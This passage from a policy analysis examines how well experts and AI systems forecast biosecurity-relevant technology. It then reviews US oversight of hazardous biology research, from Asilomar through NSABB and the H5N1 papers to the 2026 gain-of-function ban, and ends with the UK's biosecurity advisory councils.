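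The study also leaves out technologies that forecasters failed to foresee, which Kott and Perconti consider its most profound limitation. They point out that missing a technology is just as serious as wrongly predicting one, because a country could face an enemy that has it. They also excluded biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so the 76 per cent figure does not directly measure the accuracy of forecasts about biological risk.

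*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test and reported much worse results. According to Kott and Perconti, a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the time horizon either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 therefore had to come true between 2007 and 2013. About 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but 14 per cent of those for 11 years or more did.

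The two tests treat early arrivals differently. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a technology would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success, since the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the technology appeared about eight years before their window opened. The stricter test is better for a body that issues warnings, since a government that had planned for 24 years of preparation would have had only nine.

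Fye and colleagues examined nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend in price or performance, were more accurate overall. Expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened, which suggests that experts are better at judging whether something will happen and trend data are better for judging when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so a government can't correct them by adding or subtracting a few years.

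This division of labour probably applies to dual-use technology, at least where there is something to measure. Analysts can extrapolate trends in the price of benchtop synthesizers and the length of DNA they print, but they have no comparable data on how many people want to make a pathogen.

Accuracy also seems to depend heavily on subject. In Kott and Perconti's set, forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Albright found a similar gap in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* (2002), a review of 100 innovations that two futurists in 1967 had called very likely. A panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely forecasts. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field, including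 biotechnology and agriculture.

Evidence from health is sparse. Kott and Perconti report that in 1981 researchers using the Delphi method classed 18 possible developments in mental health care as likely or unlikely to happen by 2011. They were right about 13, or 72 per cent. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the result is encouraging, though it rests on very few cases. Kott and Perconti also note that accuracy studies are scarce, citing a 2016 review of health-technology forecasting by Doos and colleagues. They also cite case studies by Lerner and colleagues, which found that revising forecasts frequently improves accuracy.

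Revising forecasts often should help in biosecurity as well, but health forecasts are easier to score than biosecurity forecasts. Trials and regulatory decisions provide public dates for checking forecasts about new drugs and devices, while no similar record is required for attempts to misuse them.

### What experts expected of AI in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from think tanks. Over half had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

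For one question, participants estimated when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving problems with virology experiments. Most thought this would happen after 2030, and the superforecasters expected a similarly long wait. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, months after the survey, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late. The institute thinks AI had probably also passed another of its thresholds, on long written questions about creating biological threats.

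The mistake mattered because the experts associated this threshold with greater danger. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI had matched the top team. A government that accepted their forecasts of both timing and risk would have planned for a fivefold increase in risk in the 2030s, although by the experts' own reasoning the increase had already begun.

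A later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found the opposite error. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. The figures are the share of novices who completed all three main tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
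|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. There were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so this doesn't show that specialists shouldn't forecast. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing a firm conclusion from one noisy result. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, so the forecasters' estimates may soon no longer be too high.

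Together, the surveys suggest that experts underestimated how well AI would do on written problems and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. The first error lowers an estimate of overall risk and the second raises it. A panel that made both could therefore reach a reasonable estimate by accident, and its members would not notice until one of the errors was corrected.

The second survey also raises doubts about the fivefold increase. It took place after o3 had passed the virology threshold, yet the median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The participants were different and the question was slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Even so, if passing the test were as alarming as the first panel had expected, the second panel's estimate should probably have been higher. Of the 65 people who answered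 again after learning the trial results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

Waiting until 2028 will not settle which estimate is right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97 per cent (0.997¹⁰) if the true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, and 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish between the estimates. Forecasters of rare disasters have to establish their credibility by predicting nearer and more frequent events, such as when a model will pass a test or what share of a trial's participants will succeed.

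### NTI's scans as a live test

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) now aims to publish an *AIxBio Horizon Scan* every six months, with predictions that anyone can check over time. For each scan, NTI reviews recent literature, consults roughly 10 to 20 experts and has a working group comment on the draft. In late 2025, Teran consulted 21 experts from academia, industry and policy for the first scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, which appeared in March 2026 and made six main predictions for the next 6 to 18 months. The follow-up, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), covers interviews up to 1 April 2026 and some AI models released later that month, so it provides an early check on those predictions.

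| Prediction for 6 to 18 months | Evidence by spring 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents work much better with biological software, especially for data analysis | Coding agents opened computational biology to more people, though some experts saw a pause in connecting models to outside biological tools | Largely borne out |
| Automated laboratories with AI spread faster, moving towards rooms that need no people | Ginkgo Bioworks became a cloud laboratory, but such laboratories still automated only particular workflows | Partly borne out |
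| New protein and genome models produce working designs more reliably | Protein design improved, but general models still struggled with cases unlike their training data | Borne out for proteins, unclear for genomes |
| Tools for designing protein binders (molecules that attach to a chosen protein) come into wider use | A faster, free design tool appeared, and published binders matched the binding strength of antibody drugs | Better tools, but little evidence on how many people use them |
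| Closed-loop systems design, run and refine experiments by themselves | OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments at Ginkgo | One clear example |
| Commercial biological tools become easier to use in plain language | OpenAI released a biology model with a link to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources | Largely borne out |

Teran concluded in spring 2026 that events were "largely continuing as expected", which is fair. But all six predictions were that something would improve, spread or emerge, in a field where nearly everything was already improving, so anyone extending existing trends would have written a similar list. The predictions have no probabilities, and the scorer has to decide how much change is enough for words such as "significant" and "wider".

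The forecast period is also imprecise. It runs from about mid-2026 to mid-2027 if counted from the interviews, or from September 2026 to September 2027 if counted from publication, so in December 2026 it is too early to call any prediction a failure. Some predictions came true almost too early to be useful. For example, the new protein design tool, RFdiffusion3, appeared in December 2025, three months before NTI published the scan.

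The forecasts for closed-loop systems are hard to score because they give different dates and may refer to different systems. The first scan forecast them within 6 to 18 months. The full spring scan puts models that continually design, test and retrain themselves two to five years away, and forecasts that they could produce rapid, compounding gains. In the article announcing that scan, Teran expects closed-loop systems with compounding gains to emerge "in the coming months". A scorable version might read: "By 30 June 2027, a commercial laboratory will complete 100 rounds of AI-directed protein design and testing without human intervention: 40 per cent."

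The series has had at least one notable miss. The winter scan does not discuss AI-assisted hacking, but in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown flaws in real software. Teran's spring scan notes that such skills could endanger high-containment laboratories and biological databases. Computer security was arguably outside the winter scan's scope, and the scan lists no defence participants, who might have filled this gap.

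In the spring, Teran considered a Senate bill on mandatory DNA synthesis screening the most significant policy development, but thought its prospects were unclear. The next major step was instead the White House's November 2026 screening policy for recipients of federal funds.

NTI's approach still has an advantage over a single large exercise. Scanning every six months lets the organisers correct mistakes while they matter, and inviting previous participants back shows whose judgement was good. For example, the 2019 bioengineering list included cloud laboratories among the issues expected to become relevant within five years. A one-off scan at that time would not have captured the fact that they still handled only a narrow range of work in 2026.

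### Who should do the forecasting

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on questions that resolve within months. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting bots. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events in the first months of the year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each round. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

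| Round | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Although four of the ten professionals beat every bot, the gap in the summer round was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute reaches a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but it last surveyed the superforecasters in 2024 and has to extrapolate from their results.

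Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten. A body therefore needs to know which forecasters are good, not just add more of them. That requires a record of past forecasts, which few biosecurity panels have for their members.

These contests use questions written by others, with answers that become public within months. Horizon scanners must come up with their own questions, many about events years away. The record of long-range technology forecasts gives little reason to expect either people or machines to predict precisely when those events will happen.

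It is probably best to divide the work. Specialists from companies, universities, government and defence would propose developments and turn them into dated, checkable questions. They know what is feasible, and Fye and colleagues found that experts are good at judging whether things will happen. Proven generalists and AI systems would then join the specialists in estimating probabilities, using trend data to help with timing. An AI system can repeat its forecasts every day, and a sudden change could prompt the panel to meet early. Someone outside the panel should keep the rejected proposals and score the forecasts.

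None of this needs to be expensive. The conservation scan had an annual budget of £9,000 and often spent less, according to the Applied Ecologists blog. Checking 20 dated questions once a year would add little to the cost.

Scoring forecasts would also let the panel judge defence members by their track record when their reasons are classified. After 50 scored questions, the other members would have a fair idea of how much weight to give a 40 per cent forecast that such a member couldn't explain.

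## What happened when US boards judged hazardous biology research?

The United States has had official advisers on hazardous biology for half a century, long enough to compare their advice with what the government did next. The advisers often identified the right kinds of research to worry about. But they tended to consider a particular experiment only after someone had done it, and the government took years to act on their broader recommendations.

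### Asilomar and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The year before, several leading biologists had asked colleagues to postpone some of these experiments, fearing that bacteria with new genes might escape and cause disease. Most participants were molecular biologists. The biotechnology industry barely existed, and although a few lawyers spoke and some journalists watched, politicians, defence officials and public-interest groups played no significant part.

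The participants agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised on the rules and reviewed the harder cases.

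The Asilomar organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The first omission looks serious in hindsight, because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was then expanding a secret weapons programme. The scale of that programme became known only in 1992, according to the National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026). Defence officials might not have known much about it in 1975 either, but they would have had a reason to ask about deliberate misuse.

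The advisory committee was at first a group of scientists. In 1978 the health secretary enlarged it to include members with backgrounds in law, public health and public policy. Its influence came from NIH funding, because a university that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants. Companies without federal funding followed the guidelines voluntarily.

NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as evidence accumulated, and the feared epidemics did not follow. If the precautions alone had prevented a disaster, relaxing them should have caused some trouble, so much of the original fear was probably misplaced. Temporary caution was still reasonable when nobody had the evidence, and it was easy to reverse. The committee later spent much of its time on human gene therapy, until NIH replaced it in 2019 with a panel on new technologies in general. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposed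 replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards and gives local biosafety committees a stronger role.

### A board that waits to be asked

The anthrax letters of 2001 shifted attention from accidents to misuse. In 2004, a National Academies report introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" and called for a national advisory board. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) first met on 30 June 2005.

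The board's legal basis is the Public Health Service Act and a 2006 pandemic-preparedness act. Its charter is on NIH's official page for the board, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. The health secretary may appoint up to 25 voting members, with expertise in fields such as virology, plant health, intelligence, law enforcement, scientific publishing and industry. Government departments, including Defense, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence send non-voting members. The design therefore includes academia, business and defence but not elected politicians.

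NIH now lists only five voting members, alongside 11 from government. One of the five works for a company, Ginkgo Bioworks, and the others come from universities and a hospital system.

The board addresses issues "at the request of the United States Government". An NIH employee calls or approves every meeting, approves every agenda and can adjourn a meeting. A member who hears about a worrying new technique at a conference can tell officials, but the board cannot decide by itself to investigate. It therefore gives policy advice on questions the government already has, and has little power to spot new risks.

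The board would hardly have the resources to scan for emerging risks anyway. Its 2024 charter puts the annual cost at $147,127, plus $43,539 for a fifth of one employee's time. The charter's estimate is about three meetings a year, but NIH lists only 28 between June 2005 and November 2024. It lists none between 23 January 2020 and 28 February 2022, which covers most of the COVID-19 pandemic and the start of the dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory. The list omits at least one closed meeting, so the board was probably somewhat more active than these figures suggest.

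The board can still anticipate risks when it is asked the right question. In December 2006, responding to a request, it warned that synthetic DNA could give people access to dangerous pathogens without a natural sample, and recommended that the government develop screening standards for suppliers. The board gave this warning early, but the government was slow to act. It issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in April 2024, more than 17 years after the warning, the White House first required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen.

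The request about AI came later in the technology's development. NIH asked the board to study the risks of biological AI tools, computer-based experiments and the datasets behind them. The request cites a NIST draft from July 2024, so it reached the board more than two years after researchers published the experiment in which a drug-discovery tool proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. It was a good assignment, covering model testing, checks on users and ways to limit access to the riskiest data. But the board's last listed meeting was on 21 November 2024, and NIH lists no report on the subject.

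### The bird flu papers

NSABB's most revealing test began in 2011, after two NIH-funded teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread more easily between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to know whether natural strains could become a pandemic threat and which changes public health laboratories should watch for.

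Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. According to the National Academies, the journals flagged both manuscripts for dual-use potential. The government then asked NSABB whether the papers should be published.

In December 2011, the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It wanted the full versions shared privately with scientists and health officials who had a good reason to see them. The recommendation did not bind the journals or the researchers, but they delayed publication while officials tried to work out how to share the details. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which ended up lasting about a year.

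Board members defended the recommendation in a joint article, arguing that the possible harm was unusually large and that biology needed a discussion like the one at Asilomar. Critics thought that withholding the details would mainly hurt people trying to prevent a pandemic. The virologist Peter Palese argued that the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, published in full in 2005, had led to useful research on drugs and vaccines because other laboratories could build on it.

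This disagreement was partly about who would use the information. It could help a surveillance laboratory in Asia recognise a dangerous strain sooner, but it could also help a hostile laboratory find a strain to start from. Biologists could estimate the benefit to surveillance, but intelligence agencies were better placed to judge the risk of misuse.

In February 2012, the World Health Organization held a meeting of 22 people, mostly flu specialists, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US government asked NSABB to review them again, and the board met privately on 29 and 30 March. It considered revised manuscripts, heard from both research teams and received a classified briefing.

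The board then reversed its position. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the main results of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The majority had changed its mind for several reasons. The revised papers explained the results more clearly and made clear that Fouchier's altered virus was less deadly when it spread through the air than early accounts had suggested. The board also concluded that the information would not immediately enable misuse and might improve surveillance, since some of the relevant changes already existed in natural strains. Finally, officials had not found a workable way to give the details only to approved people, partly because of export controls and freedom-of-information law.

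The clearer data and the value for surveillance bear on whether publication was dangerous or useful. The lack of a secure way to share the papers made the board's preferred option, restricted access, unavailable, but it didn't make full publication any safer. If the government had built a secure sharing system in advance, the board could have chosen between the two.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had served on the board since its start, objected to the process as well as the result. In a letter to NIH, he argued that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers in a way that favoured publication, and that the board had heard too little from people without a stake in the research. NIH rejected the charge. The charter was weak in one respect, because it let the agency that had paid for the experiments control the agenda of the board that judged them. Osterholm's complaint does not,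 however, prove that the meeting was biased.

The board did report how its members voted, so readers could see that its advice on the second paper was contested. The board could not enforce that advice. The Dutch government had more power and required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. It granted the licence in April 2012.

Nobody is known to have misused either paper since then, but that would also be likely if the papers carried a small risk.

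NSABB reviewed the manuscripts too late to prevent an accident during the experiments. The earliest sign of a risk was in the grant applications, which NIH had seen years before, and by the time the board received the manuscripts, the altered viruses were already in laboratory freezers. The board could still affect who read about them. In 2007, it had proposed that researchers and institutions check federally funded projects for potential misuse from the start. The government issued its first policy of this type on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the papers.

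### Ten years of reviews

That policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The seven came largely from the board's 2007 proposal and included making an agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment and making it more transmissible. A second policy, in 2014, required universities and other institutions to review such work.

In the same year, accidents at federal laboratories, including the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials on the NIH campus, revived the argument over gain-of-function research. That July, NIH ended the service of about half of NSABB's founding members, so the board lost much of its experience shortly before the next debate. In October, the White House paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and asked the board how the government should evaluate such experiments.

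In May 2016, the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research raised serious concern, and that this share needed extra review before funding. The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017, and the health department set up a review panel and lifted the pause that December. In the following years, the panel reviewed only a handful of projects. Few projects may have met the definition, or the funding agencies, which decided what to send the panel, may have applied the definition too narrowly. Outsiders could not easily tell, because the department did not publish the names of the panel's members.

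The government asked NSABB to re-examine the rules in early 2020 and again in 2022. In its March 2023 report, *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science*, the board recommended extending review to any pathogen that researchers could reasonably expect to turn into a pandemic threat, even if the original was mild. It also wanted to end blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. Supporters thought the changes would close obvious gaps, while many virologists feared they would delay routine research on common viruses.

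The White House adopted much of this advice in May 2024. The new policy merged the earlier ones and divided research into two categories. Work that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen required an additional review by the funding department. NIH planned to apply the rules to grant documents due on or after 6 May 2025. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) lists seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, where the new rules barred federal funding for research in either category.

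The board's recommendations changed a government-wide rule within 14 months, making this one of its clearest successes in getting its advice adopted. But on 5 May 2025, the day before NIH was due to start applying the rule, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days.

| Rules | What they covered | Who reviewed the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 guidelines | Recombinant DNA | Local committees, with NIH and its advisory committee for difficult cases |
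| 2012 and 2014 policies | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins | Funding agencies and research institutions |
| 2017 guidance | Research expected to create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens | A health department panel |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, plus work that might create a pandemic threat | Institutions and funding agencies, with department-level review of the riskiest work |
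| 2026 policy | Seven outcomes for any biological agent | Institutions, funding agencies and one government-wide body, with a funding ban on the riskiest work |

### From review to prohibition

The executive order also told agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready. In June 2025, NIH adopted a broad working definition of such research, which the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) reproduces. The definition covered research on a disease-causing agent or toxin that might cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". Grant holders had less than two weeks, until 30 June, to report work that met the definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research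 ‘effective immediately’*.

About 40 projects were still on hold in September 2026. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that roughly half of them were tuberculosis research and that the pause also stopped some work on antibodies. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. A research ban can produce false alarms, just as a forecast can, and in this case the result is lost knowledge about a disease that is already common.

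The replacement policy appeared on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months after the order's deadline. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which must meet two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

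- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of natural molecules
- disrupting a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine
- helping the agent resist treatment or avoid detection
- making it more stable or more able to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
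- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

This is close to the list NSABB drew up in 2007. The board meant it to identify research that deserved a closer look, while the new policy uses it to decide what to ban. The list now applies to any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can cause harm, rather than to 15 named agents.

A project that only has the "potential" to produce one of the outcomes, and to cause serious harm, may go ahead if a review finds that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. A laboratory's funding can therefore depend on whether reviewers see a "substantial risk" or only a "potential" one. The policy defines "potential" as a non-trivial likelihood according to relevant experts, but does not define "substantial risk". For example, if a team testing a new antibiotic expects a few bacteria to develop resistance during the study, one reviewer could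 call resistance a substantial risk, and another could treat it as a potential outcome that good safeguards would control.

ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, presents the policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* as a single, clear standard replacing several complex and subjective ones. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate matters. According to 虎嗅网, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, told reporters that the rules could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought they were meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

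The main argument for a ban is that some experiments could cause so much harm that no plausible benefit would justify them. NIH's director makes a version of this argument in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and promises stronger and more transparent oversight. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, objects that the ban's categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that investing in safe facilities and training would be better than prohibition (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). A ban makes most sense for the few experiments whose worst outcome is a pandemic. It is harder to justify for work on a treatable disease, but the boundary between the two kinds of work is unclear, so it is difficult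 to accept a ban on one without accepting a ban on the other.

Penalties could make researchers still more cautious than the text requires. Researchers must halt banned work immediately and report it within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise and report it may lose existing grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The penalties should encourage people who already have a project to disclose it, but they also give others a reason to avoid the subject.

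### The new review body

The policy creates an "independent third-party review body" to judge the uncertain cases. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, calls it the Independent Third-Party Review Board. The process has several steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether a proposal might meet the definition and confirms this in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a local committee of at least five scientific experts make an initial comparison of risks and benefits.
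3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
4. The board reviews these documents, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
5. The agency makes the funding decision.

Emergencies and projects critical to national security can get a faster review, within 30 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers report that their work raises no concern. These audits are important because a board that reviews only the projects researchers volunteer will miss those whose risks the researchers overlooked.

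The board's members must include officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and biodefence. They must have no conflicts of interest, and the board must provide their names, which corrects one fault of the 2017 panel. Intelligence and defence agencies must have a chance to share what they know, so a reviewer could learn that a hostile group was interested in a particular method. But the policy does not reserve a place for industry or include NSABB's "public perspective" category.

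The board's independence is also limited, because the agencies that fund the research set it up and officials can sit on it. Senator Rand Paul has sought stronger independence in bills for a separate oversight body. Still, a government-wide board is further removed from any single grant than an agency that reviews only its own projects.

The policy required the board to be created within 90 days of issuance, which was 18 October counting from the document's date of 20 July, or 26 October counting from its release. Guidance to institutions was due within 120 days, on 17 or 25 November, although another passage gives agencies 180 days. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published the guidance or announced the board's members, so it is too early to say how many sectors the board represents in practice.

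The delay affects research already on hold. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* keeps the flagged projects paused until the agency has its own requirements in place. A tuberculosis project that the board might approve in 90 days remains paused because the board does not exist yet.

Once the board is working, it will mainly review proposals that others send it, though this may also produce useful signals about emerging risks. The policy requires the board to publish an annual report on its recommendations. Universities that receive federal money must also tell their main funding agency each year about potentially dangerous work funded from other sources. If five laboratories independently proposed similar experiments, an analyst with all these records could notice the trend before the results reached a journal. The agencies must send their findings to the White House, but nobody is specifically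 required to look for such trends. Privately funded laboratories with no federal money are only encouraged to follow comparable procedures.

The policy treats AI separately. Purely computational research remains eligible for funding, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. A project to build one of those designs in a laboratory falls under the ordinary rules. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology. The policy does not require the group to include companies or academics, although AI developers will often know about a new capability before the government does.

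This monitoring overlaps with the AI assignment that NSABB received in 2024, but the new policy never mentions NSABB and replaces the 2024 policy on which that assignment was based. NSABB's charter, filed on 7 April 2024, was due to expire after two years unless renewed, and NIH's page shows no renewal. The board still has a basis in law and could in principle advise on any question the health secretary asked.

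Creating a board by law gives it only limited protection. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reports that on 24 April 2026 the administration dismissed, without explanation, all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. Congress created the board and only Congress can dissolve it, but that did not prevent the dismissals.

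The National Biodefense Science Board has the forward-looking remit that NSABB lacks. It advises on "current and future trends" in biology and biotechnology, and can send its findings to committees of Congress as well as to the health department. ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* lists 13 voting seats, including four for the drug, biotechnology and device industries and four for academia. The department was accepting applications until 22 November 2026. The board's industry members could hear about a worrying technique long before anyone applied for a grant to use it, but neither NSABB's charter nor the 2026 policy gives them a formal way to warn the people who review research.

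## How has the UK brought industry, academia and defence into government advice?

The UK government hears about the risks of new biology from companies and academics through one set of channels, and from its defence and security officials through another. It has published a lot about the purpose of these channels, but very little about the advice given through them. Official inquiries into earlier arrangements found that too few outsiders had challenged the government's advisers. By late 2026, ministers had corrected some of the faults.

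### The Biosecurity Leadership Council

In its June 2023 UK Biological Security Strategy, the government promised to set up a council of outside experts. The science minister, George Freeman, chaired the first meeting of the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council on 14 September 2023. According to the UK government's *First meeting of UK science champions to cement UK leadership*, members would begin by supporting work on how to govern DNA-based technology. They would also help ministers and officials understand how people were using AI and new techniques for engineering DNA, what risks these posed, and how to reduce them.

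The UK government's page *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council* describes the council's job as giving "impartial and expert advice on emerging risks around biosecurity". Members were to contribute to wider horizon scanning, alert the biotech industry to new risks and give officials regular feedback on policy. The page lists 19 members besides the minister.

| Sector | Members | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
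| Business | 9 | Google DeepMind, GSK, AstraZeneca, Oxford Nanopore, Oxitec, Ingenza, Bronic, SynGenSys, UK BioIndustry Association |
| Universities, research institutes and networks | 6 | King's College London, Cambridge, Birmingham, the Roslin Institute, the Sainsbury Laboratory, the Global Biofoundry Alliance |
| Charities and think tanks | 3 | Wellcome Trust, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science |
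| Government advisory bodies | 1 | Regulatory Horizons Council |
| Defence, intelligence and police | 0 | None |

Business had far more weight on the council than in the 80 questions exercise of 2019, where only one of the 41 participants represented business. It also helped that the companies did different work. DeepMind develops AI models, Oxford Nanopore makes machines that read DNA, and Oxitec sells genetically modified insects. But none of them is a major supplier of made-to-order DNA, so the council had no direct view of who was ordering what DNA.

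A few members knew a lot about security. Filippa Lentzos, for example, specialises in science and international security at King's College London. But university researchers who study weapons programmes do not see current intelligence about them.

When a minister is the chair, members can give their warnings directly to someone with the power to act. But this minister was also responsible for helping the industry grow, and the announcement of the first meeting covered growth at least as much as danger. A member who thought a new product too risky to sell would have had to say so to that minister, in front of the head of the industry's trade association.

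### A new name and few records

On 9 January 2025, the government renamed the council the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. Engineering biology means designing and building new or altered biological systems, such as cells and proteins. The new name omits "biosecurity", but the panel still has a role in horizon scanning, according to the government's annual progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published in July 2026. By then the panel had added a second cohort of experts under Lord Vallance, a science minister and former government chief scientific adviser. The report does not name the new experts, so the list of 19 may be out of date.

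The government does not appear to have published minutes or terms of reference for either the council or the panel, though such documents exist for similar groups. The Engineering Biology Leadership Council (2021), an older body with a similar name, issued minutes recording who attended and which papers they discussed. The UK government's *Engineering biology advisory panel* sets out terms of reference for a separate group that deals with the industry's growth. Its members can serve up to two three-year terms.

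Some secrecy is reasonable, since a member might describe an unreleased product or a way around a safeguard. But publishing meeting dates, attendance and a list of subjects seems unlikely to help an attacker.

The lack of records makes the council's influence almost impossible to judge. Since 2023 the government has issued guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on protecting genomic data, and the main public research funder has updated its statement on research that people could misuse. The council's members may well have shaped this work, which falls within their field, but the government does not credit them with any of it. Readers can compare the American advisory board's 2023 recommendations with the rules the White House issued in 2024, but the council has published no recommendations or warnings to check against later policy or events.

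### Where the security officials sit

The UK government says security officials have their own quarterly meetings, where directors general, who are among the most senior civil servants, push departments to carry out the strategy. A subgroup of chief scientific advisers on chemical, biological and radiological security also meets every quarter to offer "expert advice and challenge on policy development". Chief scientific advisers are the senior scientists in government departments, including the Ministry of Defence. Many come from universities, so the subgroup probably combines academic and defence knowledge, but there is no sign that companies take part.

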